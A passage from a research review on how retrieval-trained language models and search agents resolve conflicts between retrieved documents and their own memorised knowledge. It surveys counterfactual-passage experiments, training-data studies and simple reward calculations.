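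Even on the original set, an agent could keep a more selective version of the habit, reading the page when it is unsure and ignoring it when it is confident. If it is confident in all 440 of its correct memories and in 20 of its wrong ones, it scores 920, which is better than copying. It could learn only from those 20 questions that a page may correct a confident memory. The agent would appear to weigh its sources until a fact it was confident about changed and it ignored the updated page.

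An agent might also resist pages more often if it writes down a remembered answer before searching. When Jeripity Venkata had models state their own answer before showing them the contradicting sentence, the share of cases in which they followed the sentence fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. At a resistance rate of 15%, more than half of the groups on the 40 questions would include an attempt that resisted, so training would have far more of these attempts to learn from. Resistance was also stronger for better-known facts, which a model is most likely to remember correctly.

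### Which assumptions lead to which habit

The agent will probably learn to copy retrieved pages if the pages are right in most conflicts, the agent already tends to accept them, and its occasional resistance depends little on whether its memory is correct. The standard recipe seems to meet the first condition, and evidence on how models treat tool outputs makes the second plausible.

Guo and colleagues produced something like this in a small transformer trained on 800 artificial questions. Each question could come with a hint from an informative or an uninformative source, and the model earned the same reward for following either, whether or not the hint was correct. After training, the model moved substantially toward hints from the uninformative source, although it still responded more to the informative one. This reward is more extreme than a search agent's, but it is close to what an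 agent receives when the pages it retrieves are almost always right.

The agent is more likely to rely on memory if it begins with that habit and already knows most of the answers. Repeating the same questions could also encourage this. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed a simple model that can predict an answer from its weights or from examples in its context, and uses whichever has the lower expected error on each input. Predictions from the weights improve each time an input recurs, while predictions from the context continue to be wrong at times if some of the examples are irrelevant. The model therefore relies on context at first and may switch to memory later. When they fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a small Google model, to memorise certain facts, it became less able to learn from its context.

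Learning to weigh memory against the page requires more. The training questions must include enough conflicts in which memory is right and enough in which the page is right, and the agent must try both responses. It also needs some signal of how reliable its memory is, and of how reliable the page is if that varies. Chan and colleagues' model chooses case by case, but it is trained on the correct answer to every example, including those it would have got wrong. Reinforcement learning does not provide those answers. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), an earlier study, found that a mixture of common and rare items helped a model keep the ability to use both context and memory. When every class was equally common, the model relied only on context. With a moderate skew, it used context for new classes and memory for common ones.

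Neither study used reinforcement learning or planted a false answer in the context. They support the idea that the mix of training examples shapes which source a model uses, but they can't show which mix would make a search agent weigh its sources well.

### Moving to a less reliable corpus

Differences that barely affect the reward in training can matter a great deal afterwards. Suppose the agent trained on the original 1,000 questions moves to a corpus where false pages have replaced some of the correct ones, spread evenly over the questions. With these invented numbers, the scores become:

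| Correct pages replaced | Always copy | Always use memory | Weigh perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 440 | 940 |
| 20% | 720 | 440 | 840 |
| 50% | 450 | 440 | 690 |

The advantage of weighing over copying grows from 40 points to 120 and then to 240. When false pages replace more than about 51% of the correct ones, copying scores worse than not searching. The scores for weighing are calculated for an agent that always recognises which source is right, so a real agent would do worse.

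An agent that learned to weigh its sources perfectly in the training corpus could still trust the new pages too much. If every training page came from a corpus that was right 95% of the time, the agent could always follow the page unless it was more than 95% sure of its memory, so it never needed to estimate reliability. In the 70% corpus, that rule would make it switch from McComb to New Orleans when it should not. To learn to adjust the threshold, the agent would have to train on sources of differing reliability and be able to tell them apart.

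Telling the agent that the new corpus is unreliable may not be enough. Guo and colleagues gave two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer and told them how often its source was right. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the log-odds of the suggested answer by 5.89, but the increase was only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Both models also moved toward suggestions from a source described as never right. When the suggestion appeared in a mock retrieved passage, a warning not to trust the passage weakened the suggestion's influence but did not remove it.

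The harm from a bad page also depends on what the model already knows. Kawada and Kellis gave models wrong answers that were close to the right ones. On arithmetic problems the models almost never solved alone, the wrong answers raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%, perhaps because a nearly correct answer is still a useful clue. On problems they usually solved, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 22.4%. A fixed level of trust in a source therefore can't suit every question, even if the source's reliability never changes.

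A model is especially likely to accept a false page that repeats a mistake the model already tends to make. In the same experiments, Gemma 4 31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65.4% of the time, compared with 6.4% for other wrong answers of similar size. A corpus whose errors match the model's own could therefore do much more damage than one would expect from its overall error rate.

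## Tests that hand a model a passage contradicting its memory

The habit an agent learns depends partly on how, before search training, its model treats a page that contradicts its memory. To measure this, researchers usually ask the model a question without documents, write or find a passage that supports a different answer, and ask again with the passage included. The model's following rate is the share of questions on which it switches to the passage's answer.

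Early results seemed to contradict each other. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, found that models often ignored the passage and repeated what they had memorised. Xie and colleagues (2023) found that models would accept almost any well-written passage, true or false. The results differed partly because the two groups wrote their passages differently, and later work has found several other reasons.

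### One question, two contradicting passages

Both methods can be applied to a question Xie and colleagues asked ChatGPT about the capital of the Kingdom of France. ChatGPT answered Paris, explaining that the city's central location and strategic importance had made it the capital and that it had been a royal centre since medieval times. To contradict this, the experimenter needs a passage that supports Néma, a town in Mauritania.

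Entity substitution changes only the name in a passage. A passage about Paris, for example, would claim that Néma became the capital of France because of its central location and had been a royal centre since medieval times. The other details still describe Paris, so a model that has learned some French history has good reason to reject the text. In a published example of this kind, a passage gave London as the capital of the USA and placed the Washington Monument there, but ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C.

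The other method starts from the false answer. ChatGPT wrote a new passage supporting Néma, inventing an entry on the French government's website, a royal palace and several museums. This passage is just as false, but its details all refer to the same city.

The model then chooses between Paris, Néma and "uncertain". Both groups summarise the choices with a memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = memory answers / (memory answers + passage answers)

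The ratio leaves out responses that match neither the remembered answer nor the passage's. If a model gives the remembered answer on 20% of questions, the passage's answer on 50% and something else on the remaining 30%, its ratio is only 29%, even though it failed to follow the passage on half the questions.

### Where the stubbornness came from

Those invented percentages are close to what Longpre and colleagues found. They fine-tuned T5, a language model from before the chatbot era, on Natural Questions with one retrieved passage per question. Then they took questions the model had answered correctly and replaced the answer in each passage with another of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answers Germany. The model seldom gave the new answer more than half the time on altered Natural Questions passages, and it gave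 the old one up to 20% of the time. A version trained on news questions gave the old answer up to 75% of the time.

Some of the altered passages were poor evidence even for people. Human graders found 84% of them fluent, compared with 98% of the originals.

A larger cause was probably the fine-tuning, because the answers the model gave from memory were mostly ones it had recently been trained on. The memorisation ratio was 29.5% on the training questions and 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, but 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. The experimenters did not check what the model could answer without documents, so its "memory" included whatever it had learned from the training questions.

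Longpre and colleagues also trained versions of the model on lower-ranked search results, which contained the answer less often. These versions ignored contradicting passages more, while versions trained on passages that always contained the answer ignored them less. When a training passage lacks the answer, the model can only get the question right by memorising the answer. This training was supervised, but reinforcement learning might put the same pressure on a search agent, rewarding it for answering from memory when its retriever is poor and for copying from passages when its retriever is good.

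The proposed remedy added altered passages to the training set and treated the substituted answer as correct. This lowered the memorisation ratio on the familiar new questions from 27.1% to 1.9% and raised accuracy on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers by 7.1 percentage points. But no training example rewarded the model for rejecting a passage, so training encouraged it only to follow them.

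### What a coherent passage changes

Xie and colleagues tested both kinds of passage on the same eight models, which allows a fairer comparison than one between their paper and the earlier one. The models often kept their own answers when they read a substituted passage, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. When they read a generated passage, the models mostly abandoned their answers. With two generated passages contradicting the model's memory, the memorisation ratio on PopQA was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for PaLM 2. It was below 5% for all five open models.

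The generated passages may have differed in more than coherence, since they also asserted the false answer more directly, sometimes citing an official source. The researchers read 50 cases in which a model had kept its remembered answer despite a generated passage. Most involved either common sense that was hard to override or a passage that did not clearly contradict that answer.

*Memory vs. Context?*, a replication study from September 2026, covers 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Its basic prompt contains a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, followed by a question about Poland's capital. Replacing the statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model follow the context more often, by 1 to 57 percentage points, with a median of 19.

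The replication also found that following rates changed when the added text contained no new evidence. Putting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised Pythia 2.8B's rate from 29% to 93%, but lowered the rate in some models from other families by as much as 39 points. Stating the falsehood twice in a row brought every Pythia model's rate to between 85% and 97%.

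### How wrong the page is, and how sure the model is

Wu and colleagues varied the size of the error in the passage. Their 1,294 questions cover drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. For the doses, news figures and sports records, they multiplied the correct number by ten factors, from 0.1 to 10. For names, a language model wrote three increasingly absurd versions. Bob Green, for example, might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

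In one example, the question was the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, while the correct document gave 30 mg. With that document, the model changed its answer to 30 mg, but it also answered 45 mg when an altered document gave that figure. When documents gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg. The model seems to have adopted a document's figure only when it was plausible, which was not enough to distinguish the correct 30 mg from the false 45 mg.

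Across the dataset, too, models followed a document less often the further its answer was from their own. This protects a model from absurd errors but not from plausible ones, and it could also lead the model to reject a surprising answer that is true.

Models also followed the passage less often when they were more confident in their own answers. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability a model gave to the tokens of its answer without documents. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the rate at which the model followed the passage fell by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the subject. The ideal agent in the previous section would switch much more sharply from following the page to keeping its own answer, at the point where its confidence equals the page's reliability. Token probabilities are a rough measure of confidence, which would flatten the slope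 somewhat, but the models still seem to use only part of the information they have about their own reliability.

A simple correction raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. The researchers ranked the answers given without the document by probability, ranked the answers given with it separately in the same way, and for each question kept whichever answer ranked higher in its group. The rate at which the model wrongly kept a remembered answer also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%. The correction helped overall on this test, where each correct document had between three and ten altered versions. On a corpus like the 2018 Wikipedia, where pages are right in most conflicts, it could easily do more harm than good.

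### Real pages that correct wrong memories

In most of these tests the planted passage is false, so a model that follows it answers wrongly. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) studied the opposite case in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. They searched six datasets for questions that a model answered wrongly from memory, then gave the model a real passage containing the right answer. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla had contracted malaria in 1873, when the correct answer, given in the passage, was cholera.

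The three open models in the main results kept their original wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Llama 2 7B and Mixtral switched to the right answer about 77% of the time on average. In about 21% of cases they misread the passage and switched to a different wrong answer, which was roughly ten times as common as keeping the original one.

Wu and colleagues found similar rates when they gave six models a single passage, with the models keeping their own answer 4% to 7% of the time when only the passage was right. The models accepted a wrong passage far more often when their memory was right, from 31% of the time for Claude Opus to 63% for GPT-3.5.

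In the few cases where the model kept its wrong answer, the passage often mentioned that answer. For example, one question asked for the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show, and the passage named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. The model had answered Beyoncé from memory, and it gave the same answer after reading the passage. When Llama 2 7B kept a wrong answer, that answer appeared in the passage 32% to 88% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 28% across all conflicts.

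To test whether models keep a wrong answer because it appears in the text, Kortukov and colleagues added the wrong answer after the passage under the label "Unrelated text". Llama 2 7B then kept its wrong answer on 12.5% of Natural Questions conflicts, up from 1.4%. Any plausible name in the same place might have caused some of that increase. In a second test, they blanked out part of the wrong answer wherever it appeared in the passage. This reduced how often models kept their wrong answer by at most 1.8 percentage points, and accuracy mostly fell slightly too, so the models were often giving a different wrong answer. Some of these passages were probably hard for the models to read anyway.

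The same bias may explain another of Xie and colleagues' results. GPT-4's memorisation ratio was 8.9% when it saw two passages contradicting its memory, but adding one supporting passage to those two raised the ratio to 50.3%. ChatGPT's rose from 3.7% to 30.0%. With one passage on each side, order strongly affected some models. Llama 2 7B's ratio was 33% when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came last.

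Extra documents that take no side seem to weaken the influence of any one page, whether or not it is right. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents, GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 38% of the time instead of 58%, and the right answer 87% of the time instead of 90%. The tradeoff was worse for Claude Opus, which adopted the wrong answer 24% of the time instead of 29%, and the right answer 78% of the time instead of 90%.

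### Familiar facts and changing facts

Some models are less likely to follow a contradicting passage when it concerns a well-known subject. Jeripity Venkata divided 450 PopQA questions into three groups by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. After first stating their own answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both followed the contradicting sentence on about 95% of the questions about the least-viewed subjects, but on 72% and 71% of those about the most-viewed subjects. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate hardly differed between these two groups, at 96% and 95%.

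Stating an answer first made GPT-5.5 more resistant to a contradicting sentence, but only when that answer appeared as an earlier turn in the conversation. When a single prompt described the model's earlier answer instead, it still followed the contradicting sentence 98% of the time.

Resisting a contradiction is useful only if the model does it mostly when its own answer is right. Only Llama 4 Maverick clearly resisted more when it was right. After a reminder of its earlier answer, it followed the contradicting sentence 83% of the time if that answer had been wrong and 57% if it had been right. The differences for the other four models were small and not statistically significant.

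An agent might lose even Llama's level of discrimination during training. In the invented training set from the previous section, only the page was right on 500 questions and only memory was right on 40. An agent that resisted at Llama's rates would resist wrongly on about 85 questions and rightly on about 17, so training would penalise resistance five times as often as it rewarded it. This assumes that the agent resists true pages as often as Llama resisted false ones, which the experiment did not test.

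The link with familiarity does not hold for every model. In *Memory vs. Context?*, 17 of the 31 models relied clearly more on memory for countries whose names are common in written text. Two of the larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, did not. They may have been trained on so much text that their memory of obscure countries' capitals is just as firm. If so, familiarity would be a poor predictor of whether strong models resist a contradicting passage, at least on easy facts.

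*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared static facts with facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. It identified changing facts by counting edits in Wikidata, a public database, and disputed facts by finding Wikipedia edits that other editors had reversed. It then measured how far a passage shifted the answers of three models with about 7 billion parameters each. Passages about static facts shifted the models' answers the most, and models were harder to update on facts for which they held several competing answers.

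If this holds more widely, it is a problem for retrieval, because when facts change, the model is most likely to be out of date and a new page is most likely to be right. But the evidence is mixed. Jeripity Venkata found that the number of Wikidata edits did not predict resistance after controlling for page views. Most of the questions in that sample were about films and books, whose directors and authors do not change, so the edit counts may have mostly reflected routine upkeep.

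### The wording of the request

The tests so far varied the passage and the fact but kept the request roughly the same. Changing the request can have a larger effect than changing either. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) used the same conflicts in five kinds of task, including copying out a sentence, answering only from the passage, answering only from memory and reporting both views. They first identified beliefs that each model held consistently across several wordings. For example, one model believed that a boulder had made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. The researchers contradicted this with a plausible cause, the gravity of Mars, and an implausible one, a dance party.

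A passage that contradicted the model's memory made little difference when the model only had to copy a sentence, but it caused many errors when the model had to ignore the passage. On tasks that required memory alone, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. The model also made the opposite error when it had to answer only from the passage, scoring about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with an agreeing passage.

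Jeripity Venkata tested how instructions affected five models. When told to use only the document, all five followed the false sentence essentially every time. The table shows how often they followed it in three other conditions, the last of which used a subset of 100 questions.

| Model | Document alone | After stating its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
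| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |

Claude and GPT-5.5 could still give their own answers with the false sentence in view, so their near-total deference in the first column reflects how they interpreted the request more than any loss of memory. Unlike them, DeepSeek resisted more when it stated its own answer first than when it was given an explicit instruction. A ranking of these models by their resistance to the false sentence would depend on the column used.

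Much smaller changes in wording can also matter. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital when a plain question followed the false statement. When the prompt ended with an unfinished sentence, "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name, the model gave the remembered capital 95% of the time. This difference of 95 percentage points is larger than the 80-point maximum reported in the paper's abstract. The change may be reasonable, because "of course" suggests that common knowledge will follow.

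These tests used raw text completions of at most ten tokens, without the chat format that instruction-tuned models normally use, so the exact figures may not carry over to ordinary use. The results still make any single following rate hard to interpret. An agent that gets no instruction about doubtful pages, as in Search-R1, has to infer from the rest of the request whether to trust them. Reinforcement learning could change that inference without changing what the model knows or how well it judges evidence.

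### When following counts as success

Researchers also disagree about which answer a model should give. Longpre and colleagues wanted models to answer from the altered passage, because they were studying systems that need to keep up with changing facts. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FIDES*, take the same view and call it "stubborn hallucination" when a model keeps its remembered answer. Their method runs the model with and without the document and combines the scores it gives each possible next token:

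final score = (1 + α) × score with document − α × score without document

The weight α grows at points where the document disrupts the model's predictions most. On Natural Questions passages with plausible false substitutions, Llama 3 8B adopted 88.2% of the planted answers with the method, up from 70.2% without it. The paper counts this as better faithfulness to the document, but acknowledges that the method will also make the model follow wrong evidence. Wu and colleagues score answers against the facts, so they would count a similar change as an increase in errors whenever the model had remembered the right answer.

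The choice of grader can also make the results less reliable. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark answers against a reference and compared its marks with human ones on 50 examples. On a standard scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o and the human annotator scored 0.79, compared with 0.90 for two humans. In one example, the model was asked whether a toothache can be treated at home and given a passage that recommended motor oil. The model repeated the passage, which matched the reference answer of "yes", but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. A grader that draws on its own memory in this way could underestimate how often a model follows false passages.

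In all of these experiments the researchers choose the passage, so the model cannot look for a second source or go back and check the first. A search agent can do both, but its queries also influence what it reads. If it includes its remembered answer in a query, the retriever tends to return pages that mention that answer. Kortukov and colleagues found that models were more likely to keep a wrong answer when it also appeared in the passage.

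## Experiments that vary the training data and then test for conflict

Those tests used models whose habits had already formed. To learn where such habits come from, a few groups have changed the training data and then given the resulting models passages that contradict their memory. None of these groups trained a search agent by reinforcement learning, but their experiments give the most direct evidence of what a model learns when documents seldom mislead it. Some training with documents makes models rely more on context and some makes them rely more on memory, so the results at first seem to disagree.

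### Reliance on context rises, then falls

Instruction tuning is a stage after pretraining in which a model learns from example requests paired with good responses. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found that this tuning made models rely more on their context only at first, even though many requests come with a text to work from. They tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on three public instruction sets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca) and tested each model every 50 steps on material that contradicted well-known facts.

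Some test passages were invented histories, such as one in which an earthquake in 2030 leads the Afghan government to move its capital from Kabul to Herat. Others were biographies with altered details. A third test asked the model to give the wrong ending to a familiar saying, such as completing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy".

Before tuning on TULU, Llama 2 7B gave the passage's answer about 40% of the time on the invented histories. The rate rose to almost 90% early in tuning, then gradually declined. On the sayings, it rose from 40% to 70% and then fell. The model's average score on ordinary benchmarks, one of which tests reading comprehension, kept improving throughout, so a developer watching only those scores would have missed the decline.

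The same rise and fall appeared across the three model families and the three instruction sets, even when the prompt told the model to answer only from the context. Goyal and colleagues call this context-parametric inversion and treat it as a failure. But the passages in their question-answering tests were false, so a model that relied on them less also made fewer factual errors. The decline does harm if the model becomes equally resistant to true corrections, but they did not test whether it does.

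### The examples that cause the fall

Reliance on context often peaked well before the model had seen every training example once, so the later fall was not overfitting in the usual sense. The model also had not just memorised the tested facts during tuning. About 5% of Alpaca mentions countries or their capitals, and removing those examples did not prevent the fall on questions about capitals.

Reliance on the supplied text also fell when Goyal and colleagues trained only on the roughly 30% of Alpaca's requests that include a text, so a shortage of documents in the training data was not the cause either. The same happened when they trained on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set in which every passage contains the answer word for word.

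The result depended on whether the model needed the text to answer. Goyal and colleagues call an example context-critical if it can't be answered without the text, such as a request to rank players by a table of scores. A question about which country Lionel Messi plays for is easy to answer without the attached account of his career. They estimated how much each example depended on its text by removing the text and measuring how improbable the model then found the correct response. When they dropped the quarter of examples that were easiest without their text, reliance on context barely fell on either Alpaca or SQuAD.

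The dropped examples involve no conflict, because the text and the model's memory support the same answer. In the invented training set used earlier to calculate rewards, they would be the 400 questions where memory and page are both right. A model can therefore come to rely more on memory even if no document has ever misled it, which complicates the prediction that a model trained on clean documents learns to copy from them.

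Goyal and colleagues explain the timing with a one-layer transformer that reads a context token, a subject token and a relation token, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital". Its answer depends on how it divides its attention between the context token and the subject token, which triggers recall of the memorised fact. Training minimises −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct answer, so each example's effect on the model is roughly proportional to 1 − *p*.

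Suppose *p* starts at 0.05 on context-critical examples and 0.6 on examples where memory already has the answer. The pushes are 0.95 and 0.4, so the context-critical examples dominate and attention moves to the context. Once the model has learned to use the context, *p* might be 0.98 and 0.9, so the pushes are 0.02 and 0.1 and the examples answerable from memory dominate. On those examples, the subject token predicts the answer better than the context token does, so moving attention back to the subject reduces the loss further.

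The formal result covers the first two updates. On a test question where context and memory conflict, let

*M*ₜ = P(context's answer) / [P(context's answer) + P(remembered answer)]

after *t* updates. If only the attention weights change, context-critical examples are at least as numerous as the others, and the learning rate is suitable, then *M*₁ is larger than both *M*₀ and *M*₂. Two further results concern what makes the drift worse. Examples of pure recall, with no document, pull attention toward the subject. If the other weights can change too, the model starts to memorise the answers to context-critical examples, which gradually turns them into examples it can answer without reading.

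This model is very small, and a real training run has far more than two updates. Average attention to the context did rise and then fall while Llama 2 7B was being tuned on Alpaca, but Goyal and colleagues present this as a correlation and make no causal claim about large networks.

### Remedies and their costs

Filtering out the easy examples requires a dataset that stores the text separately from the request, and many do not. Goyal and colleagues therefore added passages with substituted answers, as Longpre and colleagues had done. When the number of added passages equaled 10% of Alpaca's size, the model followed altered biographies more often, but it did no better on the sayings, and its SQuAD accuracy fell from 76% to 62%. When the passages made up only 1% of TULU, they had little effect and the decline continued.

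They also tried updating only the weights that direct attention, so that the model would memorise less. This helped on the invented histories but not on the biographies or the sayings, and it could lower benchmark scores. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) later built on the first remedy, adding counterfactual questions to a retrieval system's training so that it would rely more on its documents. Like the training that Longpre and colleagues proposed, these remedies are all meant only to make a model defer more to its documents.

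Where a text appears in the conversation may also matter. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found that tuned models became worse at using text supplied by the user when the prompt followed the chat format. The 2024 version of the paper reports that few requests in three instruction sets depend on a supplied text, and suggests that models therefore learn to give the user's words less weight. Search-R1 inserts retrieved passages into the middle of the model's own output, so this bias might not affect them.

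### Contradictions at a known rate

Public instruction sets contain an unknown amount of disagreement. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) controlled the amount in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*. They invented 50,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and major, and trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on their biographies. They then tested whether the model could recall facts about these people, whether it could extract facts from the biography of someone it had not seen in training, and which source it followed when a biography contradicted what it had learned.

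When each person appeared only once in a document, the model learned to recall facts from training but could not answer questions about a person it had not seen in training, even when given that person's biography. Documents that described each of three people twice, in different words, taught the model both to recall facts and to read them from a document, because it could use the first description to predict the second. It learned to read before it learned to recall. When a document contradicted what this model remembered, the model consistently followed the document, although without one it gave the correct remembered answer an average probability of 0.998.

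Kim and colleagues then altered details in the earlier description with a probability of 1%, 5% or 10% and left the later one correct. Even at 1%, the model shifted from following documents early in training to favoring its memory by the end. At higher rates, this shift happened earlier.

The ideal agent described earlier accepts a document's answer when the source is more reliable than its own memory, and this model roughly did so. Without contradictions, copying the earlier description always gives the right answer, which is better than the model's memory (0.998). With 1% of details altered, copying is about 99% reliable, while the model's memory averaged 0.997. Altering 1% was enough because the model knew its facts almost perfectly. A model that was 90% sure of a fact would need documents that were wrong more than 10% of the time before resisting them improved its accuracy, so the 1%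 figure can't be used to decide how many false pages a search agent should see in training.

The contradictions also made the model worse at using information in its context. The table shows how often, at the end of training, it correctly answered questions about people it had not seen in training when their biographies were in the context.

| Details altered | All people equally common | Some people much more common |
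|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

When a person did not appear in the training data, the biography the model is given is its only evidence about them, so ignoring it is a mistake. The model's attention had moved from the biography to the person's name, even for names it had never seen. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model lost the ability to use the text it was given because it could answer nearly every training question from memory.

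In the right-hand column, a person's frequency was inversely proportional to their rank, so a few people appeared very often and most appeared rarely. Documents remained useful to the model for the rare people. With 1% of details altered, it came to rely on its memory for the most common 5% of people and continued to follow documents about the rarest 5%. For people between these groups, it kept its own answer more often when it was more confident. This is close to weighing memory against the document case by case, although the model adjusts only for its confidence, since every document in the experiment was equally reliable.

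Uneven frequencies alone did not produce this pattern. Without contradictions, the model gave its remembered answer about common people in only 19.5% of conflicts, compared with 97.0% when 1% of details were wrong. Making the frequencies more uneven left most people too rare for the model to remember. With 100,000 or more equally common people, the model never developed reliable recall, which it needs before contradictions can lead it to rely on memory.

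These results show roughly how a model's behavior changes with the share of conflict in its training data. With none, it copies what it reads. At 1%, it resists selectively if frequencies are uneven, and at 5% and 10% it reads less well. The results come from one small architecture and four invented facts per person. The harm at 5% and 10% also depends on random errors with no sign in the text that they are unreliable, but real pages sometimes carry such signs.

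### What later training can change

A search agent starts from a pretrained model, so it also matters whether a short second stage of training can change behavior learned in pretraining. Kim and colleagues trained their models for another 500 steps on documents about 1,000 people. A model pretrained with 1% contradictions relied less on its memory after further training on clean documents. Training with contradictions made a model pretrained on clean documents rely more on its memory, especially for facts it was confident about, and the effect was stronger at higher rates of contradiction.

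The first of these cases resembles the standard way of training search agents, in which a model is pretrained on inconsistent web text and then trained with a clean encyclopedia. It is the best evidence in this group of studies that such training would make an agent defer more to retrieved documents, though the second stage used supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning.

Evidence from full-sized models is less consistent. Kim and colleagues followed Pythia through pretraining and saw the same early preference for context give way to a preference for memory. This shift was stronger in larger models, and tuning on TULU then reversed it. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, also compared models before and after instruction tuning but found the opposite change. They presented each falsehood either as one sentence, such as a claim that Lionel Messi plays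 basketball, or as a longer passage that also said he was drafted into the NBA.

| Study | Model | False text | Followed before tuning | Followed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B | Altered capital | 5% | 78% |
| Kim and colleagues | Olmo 7B | Altered capital | 39% | 72% |
| Pandere and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | One sentence | 68% | 26% |
| Pandere and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 3B | One sentence | 65% | 22% |
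| Pandere and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | One sentence | 87% | 37% |
| Pandere and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Passage | 98% | 95% |
| Pandere and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 3B | Passage | 100% | 88% |
| Pandere and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | Passage | 100% | 99% |

Untuned Pythia followed false statements about capitals so rarely that tuning could hardly have lowered the rate, while the newer base models accepted most one-sentence falsehoods. The tuning also differed, since Kim and colleagues used models tuned on one public dataset and Pandere and colleagues used the companies' own chat versions. If those versions were tuned for much longer, they may be past the peak of the curve that Goyal and colleagues found. Nobody has checked this by running both tests on the same models.

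The last three rows matter more for a search agent than the three above them, because retrieved pages usually read like passages. The tuned models' resistance to bare assertions mostly disappeared when the same claim came with supporting detail.

Pandere and colleagues also examined the models' attention heads, which move information from one part of a text to another. Some heads push the model towards the answer in the context, and others towards the remembered one. Largely the same heads mattered before and after tuning. Of the heads ranked among the most important at either stage, between 60% and 82% were ranked there at both. Suppressing five of the heads that favour the context cut the base models' rate of following false sentences by 31 to 83 percentage points, while suppressing five random heads from the later layers made almost no difference.

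Tuning therefore seems to strengthen or weaken existing components without building new ones, which would help explain how 500 steps could shift the habit in the models that Kim and colleagues trained. Such components can still be hard to override afterwards. In the model trained with 1% contradictions, doubling the strength of the context heads raised the rate of following false biographies of common people only from 1.75% to 17.5%.

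### Training with documents always in view

Search-R1 retrieves documents for every question, so the agent gets almost no practice at answering without them. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of such practice in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*. They tuned two copies of each of three models on a set of 29,000 examples, one with relevant passages inserted before the sentences they supported and the other with only requests and responses. As in Search-R1, the passages did not count toward the loss.

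On questions with counterfactual passages, Qwen2.5 7B gave the passage's answer 71.0% of the time after tuning with documents and 58.2% after tuning without them. The rate was also higher after tuning with documents for Llama 2 7B (by 21 points) and Llama 3.1 8B (by 12 points). Lee and colleagues then checked which part of the text received the most attention as Llama 3.1 wrote each token. The supplied passage received the most for 61% of tokens in the copy tuned with documents and 24% in the copy tuned without them. The copy tuned with documents did worse than the other copy on questions that came without a passage.

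In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues separated the effect of having documents from the effect of what they said. They trained models, with and without passages, on facts that either agreed with the models' memory or contradicted it. Models trained with passages were better at using any passage at test time, true or false, and relied less on their memory. Those trained without passages memorised the contradicting answers more firmly and forgot more of what they had known.

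Even passages that agreed with memory had this effect. This can be consistent with Goyal and colleagues' result because the two studies made different comparisons. Lee and colleagues compared models trained with and without documents, whereas Goyal and colleagues compared a model with earlier versions of itself. A model could go back to relying more on memory late in training and still rely on documents more than a model trained without them.

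Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, tuned five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, and they varied whether none, four or all eight came from the question's subject. Training with a larger share of relevant documents raised accuracy when the test documents supported the right answer, and lowered it when those documents supported a wrong answer or were absent.

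Their theory defines *I*ₖ(ρ) as the least information about a task that a model's weights must hold to keep its expected error at or below ρ when it can see *k* tokens of context. For a longer context of *m* tokens,

*I*ₘ(ρ) ≤ *I*ₖ(ρ)

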